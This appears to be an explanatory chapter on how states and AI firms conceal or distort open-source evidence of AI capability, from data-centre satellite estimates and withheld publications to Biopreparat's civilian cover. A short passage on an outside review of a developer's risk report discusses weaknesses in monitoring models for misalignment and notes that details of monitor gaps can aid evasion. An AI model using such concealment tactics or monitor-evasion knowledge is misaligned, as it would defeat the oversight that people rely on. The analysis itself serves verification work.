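# Deception, denial and manipulation of open sources about AI capabilities

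## What open-source monitoring of AI sees, and how it can be misled

Open-source monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means judging AI activity from information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as research papers, job adverts, trade records and commercial satellite images. Think tanks, journalists, investors and academics use it to estimate how much computing power a company has, how many people work on its models and how good those models are. Governments also use it, alongside secret sources such as informers, intercepted messages and "national technical means", the arms-control term for satellites and sensors that one state uses to monitor another without its permission.

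Open-source monitoring is older than the AI industry. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) recalls that Hans Kristensen, a researcher who has never held a security clearance, worked with his colleague Robert Norris in 2010 to estimate the size of the US nuclear arsenal. They arrived at 5,100 warheads. As they were about to publish, the US government declassified the real number, 5,113. Their estimate was off by only 13, but the United States releases far more about its arsenal than China does.

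Those under observation may also try to distort what outsiders see. A state or firm that does this is called a concealer. It can use denial, which keeps true information from observers, or deception, which leads them to believe something false.

### The sources and what analysts infer from them

Papers and preprints (papers posted before a journal has reviewed them) show which methods a laboratory uses, sometimes what hardware it trained on, and who did the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses developers' lists of credited contributors to gauge how many people might be in a position to blow the whistle on a violation. It counts 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The true numbers are probably higher, since such lists tend to leave out people like data-centre builders and suppliers'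 staff.

Job adverts and professional profiles fill in some of what papers omit. An advert lists skills, a location and often a team. A few dozen profiles together give a rough head count and show where the staff worked before.

Customs records, where a country publishes them, show which goods crossed a border and in whose name. Company registers show who owns the buyer. Analysts combine the two to trace AI chips to their end user, the organisation that finally uses them, which may not be the one that bought them. Analysts can also use supply figures to estimate the most a country could build. Huawei's AI chips, for example, need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Such an estimate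 is useful because it holds even if a lot of smuggling goes undetected.

Building permits give early information about a data centre. Backup diesel generators pollute, so in the United States an owner normally needs an air-quality permit. The permit gives the number and capacity of the generators, which allows a first estimate of how much power the site will draw. Applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists several pitfalls: plans change, some local governments put no permits online, and backup capacity can fall well short of peak demand, increasingly so at the largest sites.

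Satellite images show what the owner has actually built. Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse by a combination of cooling units with fans on or around the building, a row of generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Cooling matters most because, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out, chillers of that size are hard to hide. When a report placed Amazon data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. According to Korda, several commercial providers now sell images at a resolution of 25 centimetres or better. Expertise in reading the images is harder to get. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* observes that the research firm SemiAnalysis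 sells its satellite-based model to companies instead of publishing it, and that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to read the images.

Released models are the most direct evidence of capability, since outsiders can test them and compare their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds economic impact and the state of automation as rougher guides, on the reasoning that developers will want to deploy powerful systems widely because doing so is very profitable. That reasoning fails for a covert project, an AI development effort hidden from other states or from the parties to an agreement. For such projects, the paper proposes using spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting AI systems that slip out of human control, likewise calls for intercepted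 communications and measurements of energy and computing use to supplement open sources, which cannot provide the same information.

### From a photograph to an estimate

Epoch AI used a series of satellite images as its source for judging when buildings at Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, began operating. The indicator, meaning an observable fact that is more likely if a given activity is under way than if it is not, was a smear of colour on the fans of the cooling towers. A satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a fan leaves coloured traces only when it is turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of operations in Building 1 to June 2025, based on those traces and the finished structure. In March 2026 Building 4 had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not yet count it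 as operational. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and Epoch AI counted the building as operational.

Two formulas lead from there to computing power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is what the computers themselves draw. The overheads allow for everything else that uses electricity or gives off heat, such as power supplies, lighting and the other parts of a server. The first formula helps to give an estimate of 170 megawatts for Horinger as of August 2026. If the chips are assumed to be Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, the second formula leads to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest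 AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The cooling estimates are more accurate than one might expect. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Where another figure was available for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because Epoch AI had a true cooling capacity to check against in only two cases and tuned the model on the reference data. Large errors can also occur without any deception. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the group mistook one type of cooling for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size.

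A concealer can act at any point along this chain. A site never enters the chain if no news report, permit or image search turns it up. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the gap exists because the group concentrates on large sites, mostly American, that opened in 2024 or later, not because of concealment. At the next link, a concealer can remove the visible sign or supply a false one. Some buildings lack the sign anyway. Standard Amazon data centres can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

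Later steps in the estimate rely more on what people report. For Horinger, Epoch AI scales the chip count by the share of racks reported to be in use across the surrounding development zone, about 76%. If the true share were 100%, the count would rise by nearly a third. The assumed type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or about 840 per megawatt, compared with about 480 at Horinger. The difference comes mainly from the chips Epoch AI believes each site contains. Photographs of the roof can't show which chips are inside, who uses them or for what.

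Open-source estimates are more robust when they draw on several independent sources. Epoch AI had six estimates of power per building for the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Anyone trying to shift that figure would have to distort several kinds of evidence consistently.

### How much an indicator is worth

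Analysts measure the weight of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of large AI data centres have long rows of cooling units outside and that 4% of other large buildings do. Seeing such rows then has a likelihood ratio of 20 (80 ÷ 4) in favour of an AI data centre.

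The ratio multiplies the odds that the analyst started with. If she first gave the building a 10% chance of being an AI data centre, her odds were 1 to 9. They become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. Had she seen no cooling units, the ratio would have been 20 ÷ 96, or about 0.2, and her estimate would have dropped to roughly 2%. This is why denial pays. Removing one sign does more than withhold a fact, because an analyst who does not suspect concealment will read its absence as evidence that nothing is there. (Evidence that someone may have faked needs a further adjustment, which comes later with the methods for testing for deception.)

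### Denial, deception and cover

Intelligence officers have used the terms "denial" and "deception" for decades. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a history by a former CIA analyst, defines denial as activity meant to impair the collection of intelligence. It defines deception as manipulating collection, analysis or public opinion with information that is false, misleading or "true but tailored", and expressly includes information placed in open sources. "True but tailored" information is important for AI because so much of the evidence comes from companies' own announcements. Fact-checking each sentence will not expose selective disclosure, which means publishing true facts chosen so that the reader draws a false or flattering conclusion.

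Denial and deception are usually used together. Godson and Wirtz (2000) explain in *Strategic Denial and Deception* that a false story convinces only while the true one stays hidden. The false story is often a cover, a plausible but false account of what a site, organisation or person is for. The Soviets called this a legend, and the best-known example is their biological weapons organisation, Biopreparat. After the First World War, Germany had "Advertising Squadrons" that supposedly offered skywriting but were the first operational units of its reborn air force. The Soviet Union also built deep underground command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, that looked like research facilities from above. According to Bruce, US Air Force analysts exposed them in the early 1980s by comparing ten years of images and investigating the anomalies.

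In 1982 Barton Whaley, who studied deception in war and in stage magic, offered a finer division, which the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) summarises. Whaley held that every deception has one part that hides the real and another that shows the false, and that each part comes in three forms. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Form | What the concealer does | An AI illustration |
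|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Keeps the real thing out of sight | A data centre sits underground, where satellites cannot see it |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Disguises the real thing as something harmless | A training cluster occupies what looks like a warehouse |
| Dazzling (hiding) | Obscures the real thing with confusion or excess | A firm issues so many overlapping capacity figures that nobody can tell which describe working hardware |
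| Mimicking (showing) | Copies something the observer trusts | A shell company, with little or no real business, passes for an ordinary cloud provider |
| Inventing (showing) | Makes up something that does not exist | A ministry announces a supercomputer that nobody has built |
| Decoying (showing) | Draws attention to a false target | A showpiece laboratory receives the press while the main project runs elsewhere |

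The boundaries between the forms are unclear. *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020) gives the example of a decoy server, which may imitate a real machine or be entirely invented. Definitions also vary. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) treats dazzling as overshadowing the real object, while *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of lying by AI agents, treats it as overloading the observer's attention. Whaley also ranked the forms by effectiveness, with masking first and decoying last. He tested the scheme by sorting a long list of magic tricks himself, and the National Research Council noted that nobody had shown that independent judges would sort them the same way. The scheme provides a useful vocabulary, but its ranking is a weak guide to deception about AI.

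Attempts to hide a facility can create new evidence of it. China covered new missile silos with inflatable domes, partly to protect them from the desert weather and partly to hide them from satellites. Once Kristensen had found the first domes, Korda and other researchers used their distinctive shape to locate three more fields, with room for 320 silos, within a month. Baker and colleagues expect that hiding AI data centres would create evidence too. Few companies know how to build a data centre under water, so a state that wanted one might have to hire a firm whose staff could reveal the project.

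### Who conceals, and from whom

A state that breaks an agreement on AI would hide the work from the other parties and from any inspectors. Godson and Wirtz cite Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear complex as a warning of what may happen to a weapons programme that others detect before the weapons are ready. A buyer who wants chips that export controls forbid mainly needs to deceive the seller and the licensing authority. Companies guard trade secrets from competitors, but they also court investors, which gives them a reason to look bigger and further ahead than they are. The same firm can hide its methods from rivals while overstating its results to the market, so an analyst cannot assume that every distortion understates what a developer can do.

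Most corporate silence is ordinary commercial secrecy. AI developers often rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a given site is often confidential. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site and marks the entry "speculative". Google's silence leaves a visible gap but doesn't give readers a false belief. Google would be deceiving them if it named a false tenant, or released true details chosen to make them infer one. Analysts can also mislead themselves. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that data is now so plentiful that people can select it to fit nearly any narrative.

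Honest firms also keep a lot confidential, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of guilt. If nine in ten legitimate data centres and every covert one kept their tenants confidential, an undisclosed tenant would be almost no evidence of a covert project, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

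## Withholding papers, data and results

The simplest form of denial is to stop publishing. It requires no false story, and outsiders can rarely prove that anything is missing. But readers who know what used to be published may notice when it stops, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did during the Second World War.

### The missing fission papers

At first, scientists openly published their research on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. In January 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner published a review that cited nearly a hundred papers, all from the year since Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had reported the discovery.

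According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official US account of the bomb project, a group of physicists enlisted Niels Bohr in the spring of 1939 to seek a voluntary halt to publication in their field. Leading American and British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist, refused, apparently because one letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Publication therefore continued for about another year, with only a few authors holding papers back. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals printed, and this time the ban largely held.

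The secrecy depended on authors censoring themselves. In May 1940 Turner wrote to Leo Szilard, the best-known advocate of secrecy, to ask whether he should withhold a letter about getting atomic energy from uranium-238. The idea pointed towards plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb, but Turner thought it too speculative to do harm. The withheld papers appeared in 1946. According to APS News (2024), the *Physical Review*'s editor, John Tate, sent a batch for publication that March and still expected criticism for it.

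Flyorov had a personal reason to watch for American papers, because he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. American physicists published no response. In 1942 he suspected that the Western Allies were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the project's scientific head, later said that the lack of an American response was "one of the foundations" of the Soviet conviction that a bomb was under way. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the remark from a book by the American physicist Herbert York. Golovin was recalling events years later, so his remark is better evidence that Soviet physicists noticed the silence than of how much it influenced Stalin.

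The ban therefore kept the papers' contents secret but revealed that there was something to hide. It may still have been worthwhile, because a rival who knows only that a project exists has learned much less than one who can read its results.

### When silence is informative

A lack of papers is informative only when an analyst had good reason to expect some. In an invented example, a laboratory publishes six papers a year on some method, at irregular intervals, so an analyst would expect three in six months. If papers appear at random, the chance of seeing none in that time is e⁻³, about 5%. For a laboratory that publishes one paper a year, the chance is e⁻⁰·⁵, about 61%. If a covert project would stop either laboratory from publishing at all, six months without a paper give a likelihood ratio in favour of such a project of 20 for the first laboratory and only 1.6 for the second.

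Silence can also have innocent causes other than chance, such as a lost grant or a new owner who forbids publication. If one in five such laboratories goes quiet for reasons like these, the probability of silence without a covert project is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, and the ratio for the busy laboratory drops from 20 to about 4.

Silence is worth investigating when papers suddenly stop appearing in an active field with known authors. Analysts expect an active field to keep producing papers. If the authors are known, an analyst can check whether they have moved to another subject or vanished from public view. A sudden stop is hard to explain by fading interest, which usually causes a slow decline.

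Fission met all of these conditions in 1940, but the signal became less specific as the war went on. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because of a lack of new research that wasn't secret, and that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced voluntary censorship of all US scientific publications. A journal that shrinks across every subject suggests that physicists are doing war work, but not specifically that they are working on a bomb. The gap in fission research was more informative because it opened in 1940, well before the United States entered the war.

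Commercial secrecy is so common in AI that an analyst learns little when a company stops describing its training methods. A university department with a long record of publishing would deserve more attention if it did the same.

### China's missing supercomputers

A state can also withhold measurements it used to supply. The TOP500 is a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, published twice a year since 1993. It includes only machines whose operators choose to run Linpack, a benchmark that times the solution of a large system of equations, and submit the result.

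Chinese centres stopped submitting their fastest machines to the Top500 list. Tom's Hardware dates the change to around 2021, after the United States had put Sunway's centre in Wuxi and the manufacturer Sugon on its "entity list", which restricts exports to the organisations named. An anonymous Chinese scientist said in the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States. insideHPC (2025) dates the change to 2017 instead. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 list, because Chik's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* reports that China still had more machines on it than any other country. More likely, ordinary Chinese systems kept appearing for some years while the best ones did not.

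Analysts knew that China's best supercomputers existed because Chinese scientists wrote about using them. Two machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, appeared in papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for achievements in supercomputing, but never on the TOP500 list. Both were believed to be exascale systems, capable of at least a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the Linpack benchmark and co-founded the list, has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit. By his account, the aim was to avoid American attention rather than to hide a lack of capability.

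The papers were a poor replacement for the benchmark. They showed that a machine could run a certain scientific calculation, but Chik notes that China disclosed fewer details than the TOP500 requires, which made the machines' capacity hard to determine. Without a measurement made the same way everywhere, analysts could no longer reliably compare countries or track the trend over time. Dongarra complained that the missing machines "alter the historical information that the list conveys".

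A Chinese computing society's list of the country's top 100 supercomputers also omits the exascale systems. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* gives the combined performance of all 100 machines as 1.398 exaflops (quintillions of calculations a second) in 2023 and 1.406 in 2024. A reader who took those totals at face value would conclude that Chinese supercomputing grew by about half a per cent in a year.

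In June 2026 LineShine, a previously unlisted Chinese machine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 at number one. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, about 80% of the machine's theoretical peak. LineShine is thus more than one and a half times as fast as all the machines in China's official 2024 top 100 combined. Part of that jump must be new construction, but an analyst working only from official lists would have had no warning of it.

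LineShine's submission does not mean that China has gone back to reporting everything. Fortune (2026) reports that the machine runs entirely on conventional processors rather than the graphics chips common in other leading machines. Tom's Hardware adds that it came only fourth on a benchmark that uses the lower-precision arithmetic typical of AI, and concludes that it is not a world-leading machine for training AI. This one submission is therefore weak evidence of the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. Its operator also chose to submit it, so it may not be representative.

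### What AI companies leave out

AI companies withhold more than they did when the field was mainly academic. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a conspicuous example, gave the model's scores on many tests but left out its size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

Later that year, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton began to measure how much such companies disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. The points cover how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that the highest scores among the ten companies in the first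 edition ranged from 47 to 54.

The average score rose by 21 points in the next edition, to 58, and then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). That is slightly above the 2023 average, so companies on the whole returned to their earlier level after a year of greater openness. The set of companies also changed between editions, which can move the average even if no company changes what it publishes. Individual scores differ greatly. In the 2024 edition, AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained 1. In 2025, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and according to Stanford HAI they disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

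When estimating capability, it matters more which facts are missing than what the average score is. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* groups the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, under the heading "upstream". In the index, the four companies selling only to other businesses earned about five times as many upstream points, on average, as the nine that sell wholly or partly to consumers. Analysts need upstream facts to work out how much effort a model took and how soon a competitor could match it. Without these facts, analysts must rely on chip sales, permits and satellite images, and their estimates carry the uncertainties of those sources.

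The index also awards points for disclosures that reveal nothing about capability, such as those on environmental and social effects, so a company with a low total score is not necessarily hiding what its models can do.

### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders can underestimate a company's capabilities even if it fully documents every product, because its best models may be unreleased. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than those they have released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, most of them anonymous. Many are alarmed about safety, which could colour how they describe the models. But some of the evidence does not depend on their word. An Anthropic mathematician used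 an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and outsiders can check a proof.

A proof shows that some internal model can do at least one very hard thing, but not how many attempts the work took, what it cost or how the model performs on other tasks.

The gap between internal and public models also varies over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed an internal system called "Model 2". As of 15 July, the company judged it better than its Mythos 5 model in some areas, worse in others and slightly more capable overall. By late November, Mills's sources described a much wider gap. The two accounts come from different kinds of source, so comparing them can't give a reliable rate of growth, but they are a reason not to assume the gap is constant.

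Estimates based on public releases are therefore lower bounds. If progress is steady, the shortfall is simple to express:

Shortfall = rate of progress × release lag

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 12 points a year on some scale, and the company releases each model three months after finishing it. The public record is then always 3 points too low, but it shows the correct rate of improvement. If the lag grows from three months to nine over the next year, outsiders see only six months' worth of progress in that year. The public trend falls to 6 points a year, although progress inside the company has not slowed, and the shortfall grows to 9 points.

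The lag could realistically grow. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and staff at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, public benchmark scores could level off just when they mattered most. This would also skew comparisons between countries. If an American company held back its best model while a Chinese competitor released everything, the American company's lead would look smaller than it is.

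Withholding can distort estimates of AI capabilities even when nobody intends to mislead. A company that delays releasing a model it can't control has a better reason for silence than most companies that conceal their work, but the estimate is wrong by the same amount. Analysts therefore need to ask how long a developer typically waits before release, and whether that has changed, before they draw conclusions from a plateau.

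### A discovery announced without its content

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), researchers at the two companies found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect the post-quantum encryption standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and said that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

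The case for withholding is strong here because a published method would help attackers at once, while replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government networks takes years. Anthropic's conduct earlier in the year also fits a policy based on harm. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

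That earlier openness makes the December silence more informative. If a laboratory publishes harmless attacks and withholds others, it probably considers the withheld ones dangerous. Outsiders can learn more from what the companies did. Both brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do just for show. Two laboratories also found weaknesses independently, which suggests that the discoveries don't depend on one company's secret technique and that others may be able to repeat them.

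Outsiders cannot judge how severe the flaws are. On 2 December the US government issued two notices about them. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the NSA alone warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both can be true if the danger is serious but not imminent, though readers could not check this. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. On the day of the joint statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies had not said whether the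 flaws affected it.

Outsiders also cannot tell when the capability first appeared, because the companies gave the date only as "in recent months". For someone tracking AI progress, the month in which a model first broke a widely used kind of cryptography would be among the most useful facts in this case.

Readers at least knew something was missing. Only people with access to the withheld findings can tell whether the facts the companies published amount to selective disclosure.

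### The private version of a risk report

Outside reviewers did get such access to Anthropic's August risk report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read a private version that was fuller than the redacted public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions was low. But after seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

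That does not establish that Anthropic removed the examples to look better, because details of what a monitor misses can help someone evade it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but METR says that the company made no redactions and that no conclusion changed. A review published under a veto normally deserves some skepticism, since readers never see the ones that a company blocks. In this case, the published criticism is evidence that Anthropic did not use its power to suppress an unwelcome finding.

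*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) also compares what the two versions said about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In public, Anthropic said that the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

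The public sentence was accurate on Anthropic's best estimate, but it would also have been accurate if the speed-up were 1.3. A sceptical reader can partly correct for this by assuming the true value is near the stated limit, since a company able to say "less than 1.5" would have said so. This works only if the reader knows whether the company wants the figure to look high or low. A developer that hopes to reassure regulators prefers a low number, but it may also want investors to see a high one.

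The difference affected the risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, and also a security reason if faster competition makes AI more dangerous. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could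 and could not discuss. Readers have to take the redacted evidence on trust, but they can tell which conclusions depend on it.

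## Civilian cover, from Biopreparat to dual-use computing

When American physicists stopped publishing on fission, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that their work had become secret. A civilian cover avoids this problem by showing outsiders ordinary work. The largest known example is Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that made medicines and pesticides while developing biological weapons, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had helped to write.

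That treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. Biopreparat's cover therefore had to satisfy its own staff, their neighbours and foreign intelligence agencies, but it did not have to withstand a visit by foreign experts until 1991.

### How the cover worked

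Accounts of Biopreparat's founding give different dates, partly because they refer to different steps. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the top-secret edict ordering its creation to 1971. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, dates the decree that launched the new weapons programme to 1971 and the one that established Biopreparat to 1973. The administrative order setting up the organisation followed in April 1974. Another edict that year promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave new biotechnology institutes an innocent reason to exist.

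Until then the defence ministry had done its weapons work mainly in its own institutes. Biopreparat's facilities officially reported to the civilian ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but according to Smithson a directorate of the defence ministry funded them and supplied most of their staff. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command from 1988 to 1992, was an army colonel who never wore his uniform to work. He carried two versions of his identity papers, one of which described him as a civilian employee.

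Estimates of Biopreparat's size depend on what they count. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) gives it about 30,000 employees in the late 1980s, out of more than 60,000 people in the whole weapons programme. Other estimates for Biopreparat go up to 40,000. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) gives 50,000 or more at 52 sites, plus another 15,000 people in the defence ministry's institutes. Davis's list of sites includes workshops and garages. Alibek counted about 40 facilities, of which about a dozen did only weapons work.

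Many of the others made real products. Biopreparat sold veterinary and pharmaceutical goods at home and abroad, and by 1988 it controlled Soviet production of vaccines and antibiotics. Davis says civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site, but that was probably not true everywhere. Alibek recalls that Biomash, a Biopreparat group that designed laboratory equipment, sent 40% of its output to hospitals and civilian laboratories. Either way, an outsider who checked whether Biopreparat made medicines would have found that it did.

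The cover story also had layers. Slides on the programme's history from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, describe an "open legend" that an institute did civilian work and a "closed legend" that it did secret research on defence against biological weapons. Only people at a third level learned that the work was offensive. The closed legend was useful because it explained the secrecy. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, gives the example of a local official who grew curious about a nearby institute and would hear that its research was defensive and therefore secret. The Soviet Union had a real defensive programme, known as Problem 5, and the treaty permits such work.

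At Vector, a virus research institute in Siberia with 4,200 staff, only 30 people had the highest clearance. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows the secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of everyone else. With 30 people, it would have about a 58% chance of staying secret for 18 years (0.999 to the power of 30 × 18, or 540). If all 4,200 had known, it would have had a 1.5% chance of staying secret for even one year.

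Staff without clearance often guessed the programme's purpose. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred Soviet bioweapons scientists, found that newcomers became suspicious when they saw the security around neighbouring buildings and were told not to talk to colleagues in nearby laboratories. They kept quiet out of fear. The layers of secrecy probably limited what each person could prove more than they hid the programme's purpose from staff.

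Some factories also had a wartime role. The chemical plant at Omutninsk, east of Moscow, had made biopesticides since the 1960s, and the military expanded it as a reserve plant that could switch to making weapons in a war. Its guards wore no uniforms. Such a plant needs no cover story in peacetime because it makes what it is supposed to make.

The anti-plague institutes, a public health network that guarded against dangerous diseases, passed virulent strains and research results to the weapons programme. Their scientists could still publish some of their work, but according to Zilinskas they never identified any of it as defence against biological weapons, even where it would have qualified. Readers abroad therefore saw what looked like public health research on plague.

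### What outsiders saw before 1989

Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea, was the programme's main open-air test site. Western aerial images from 1957 showed buildings and security that suggested a biological test site, but a US intelligence report in 1965 declined to classify it as one, partly because its test grids looked too small and unlike those at American proving grounds. Epoch AI recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi by their resemblance to a known site, but this method works only if the concealer builds in the same way.

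The best opportunity came in April 1979, when a military institute in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air after someone failed to replace a ventilation filter. At least 68 people died. About ten days after the release, a district epidemiologist told local doctors that contaminated meat was to blame, and the Soviet government kept to that story for the rest of its existence.

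The first public report in the West appeared in January 1980 in *Possev*, a small Russian émigré magazine published in Frankfurt. It described an anthrax outbreak after an explosion at a military settlement. By March the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet sources, including a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims. The patients' symptoms did not fit anthrax caught from eating meat or through a cut, and several reservists who had been inside the military compound died of the pulmonary form, which people get by inhaling spores. This was strong evidence that the spores had been in the air.

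The agency was right about the source but got many of the details wrong. In 1986 it estimated that an explosion had released 10 kilograms of anthrax, whereas Smithson puts the amount at about 100 grams.

Other experts accepted the meat story. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, interviewed senior Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986 and judged their account plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team to the city and asked victims' relatives where each person had been during the day. The victims' homes formed no clear pattern on a map, but their daytime locations lay directly downwind of the military site. This evidence came from dozens of witnesses whom nobody had coordinated, rather than from officials of the government he was checking, and it could show that the meat story was false.

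Even correctly explaining the Sverdlovsk anthrax accident would not have exposed Biopreparat. The institute where it happened belonged to the defence ministry, so the accident was evidence that the Soviet military was making anthrax but gave no sign that a civilian drug organisation was involved.

Open literature provided another clue. In the 1980s, US analysts who reviewed Soviet scientific publications found signs that several civilian ministries were taking part, and concluded that Soviet scientists were trying to genetically engineer more dangerous pathogens. They were right, but Doug MacEachin, then the CIA's head of arms control, later said that these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they so often went beyond the evidence.

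Satellite images could not establish whether Biopreparat's sites were civilian. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. Analysts could identify the plant's bunkers but could tell little about the other buildings from the outside.

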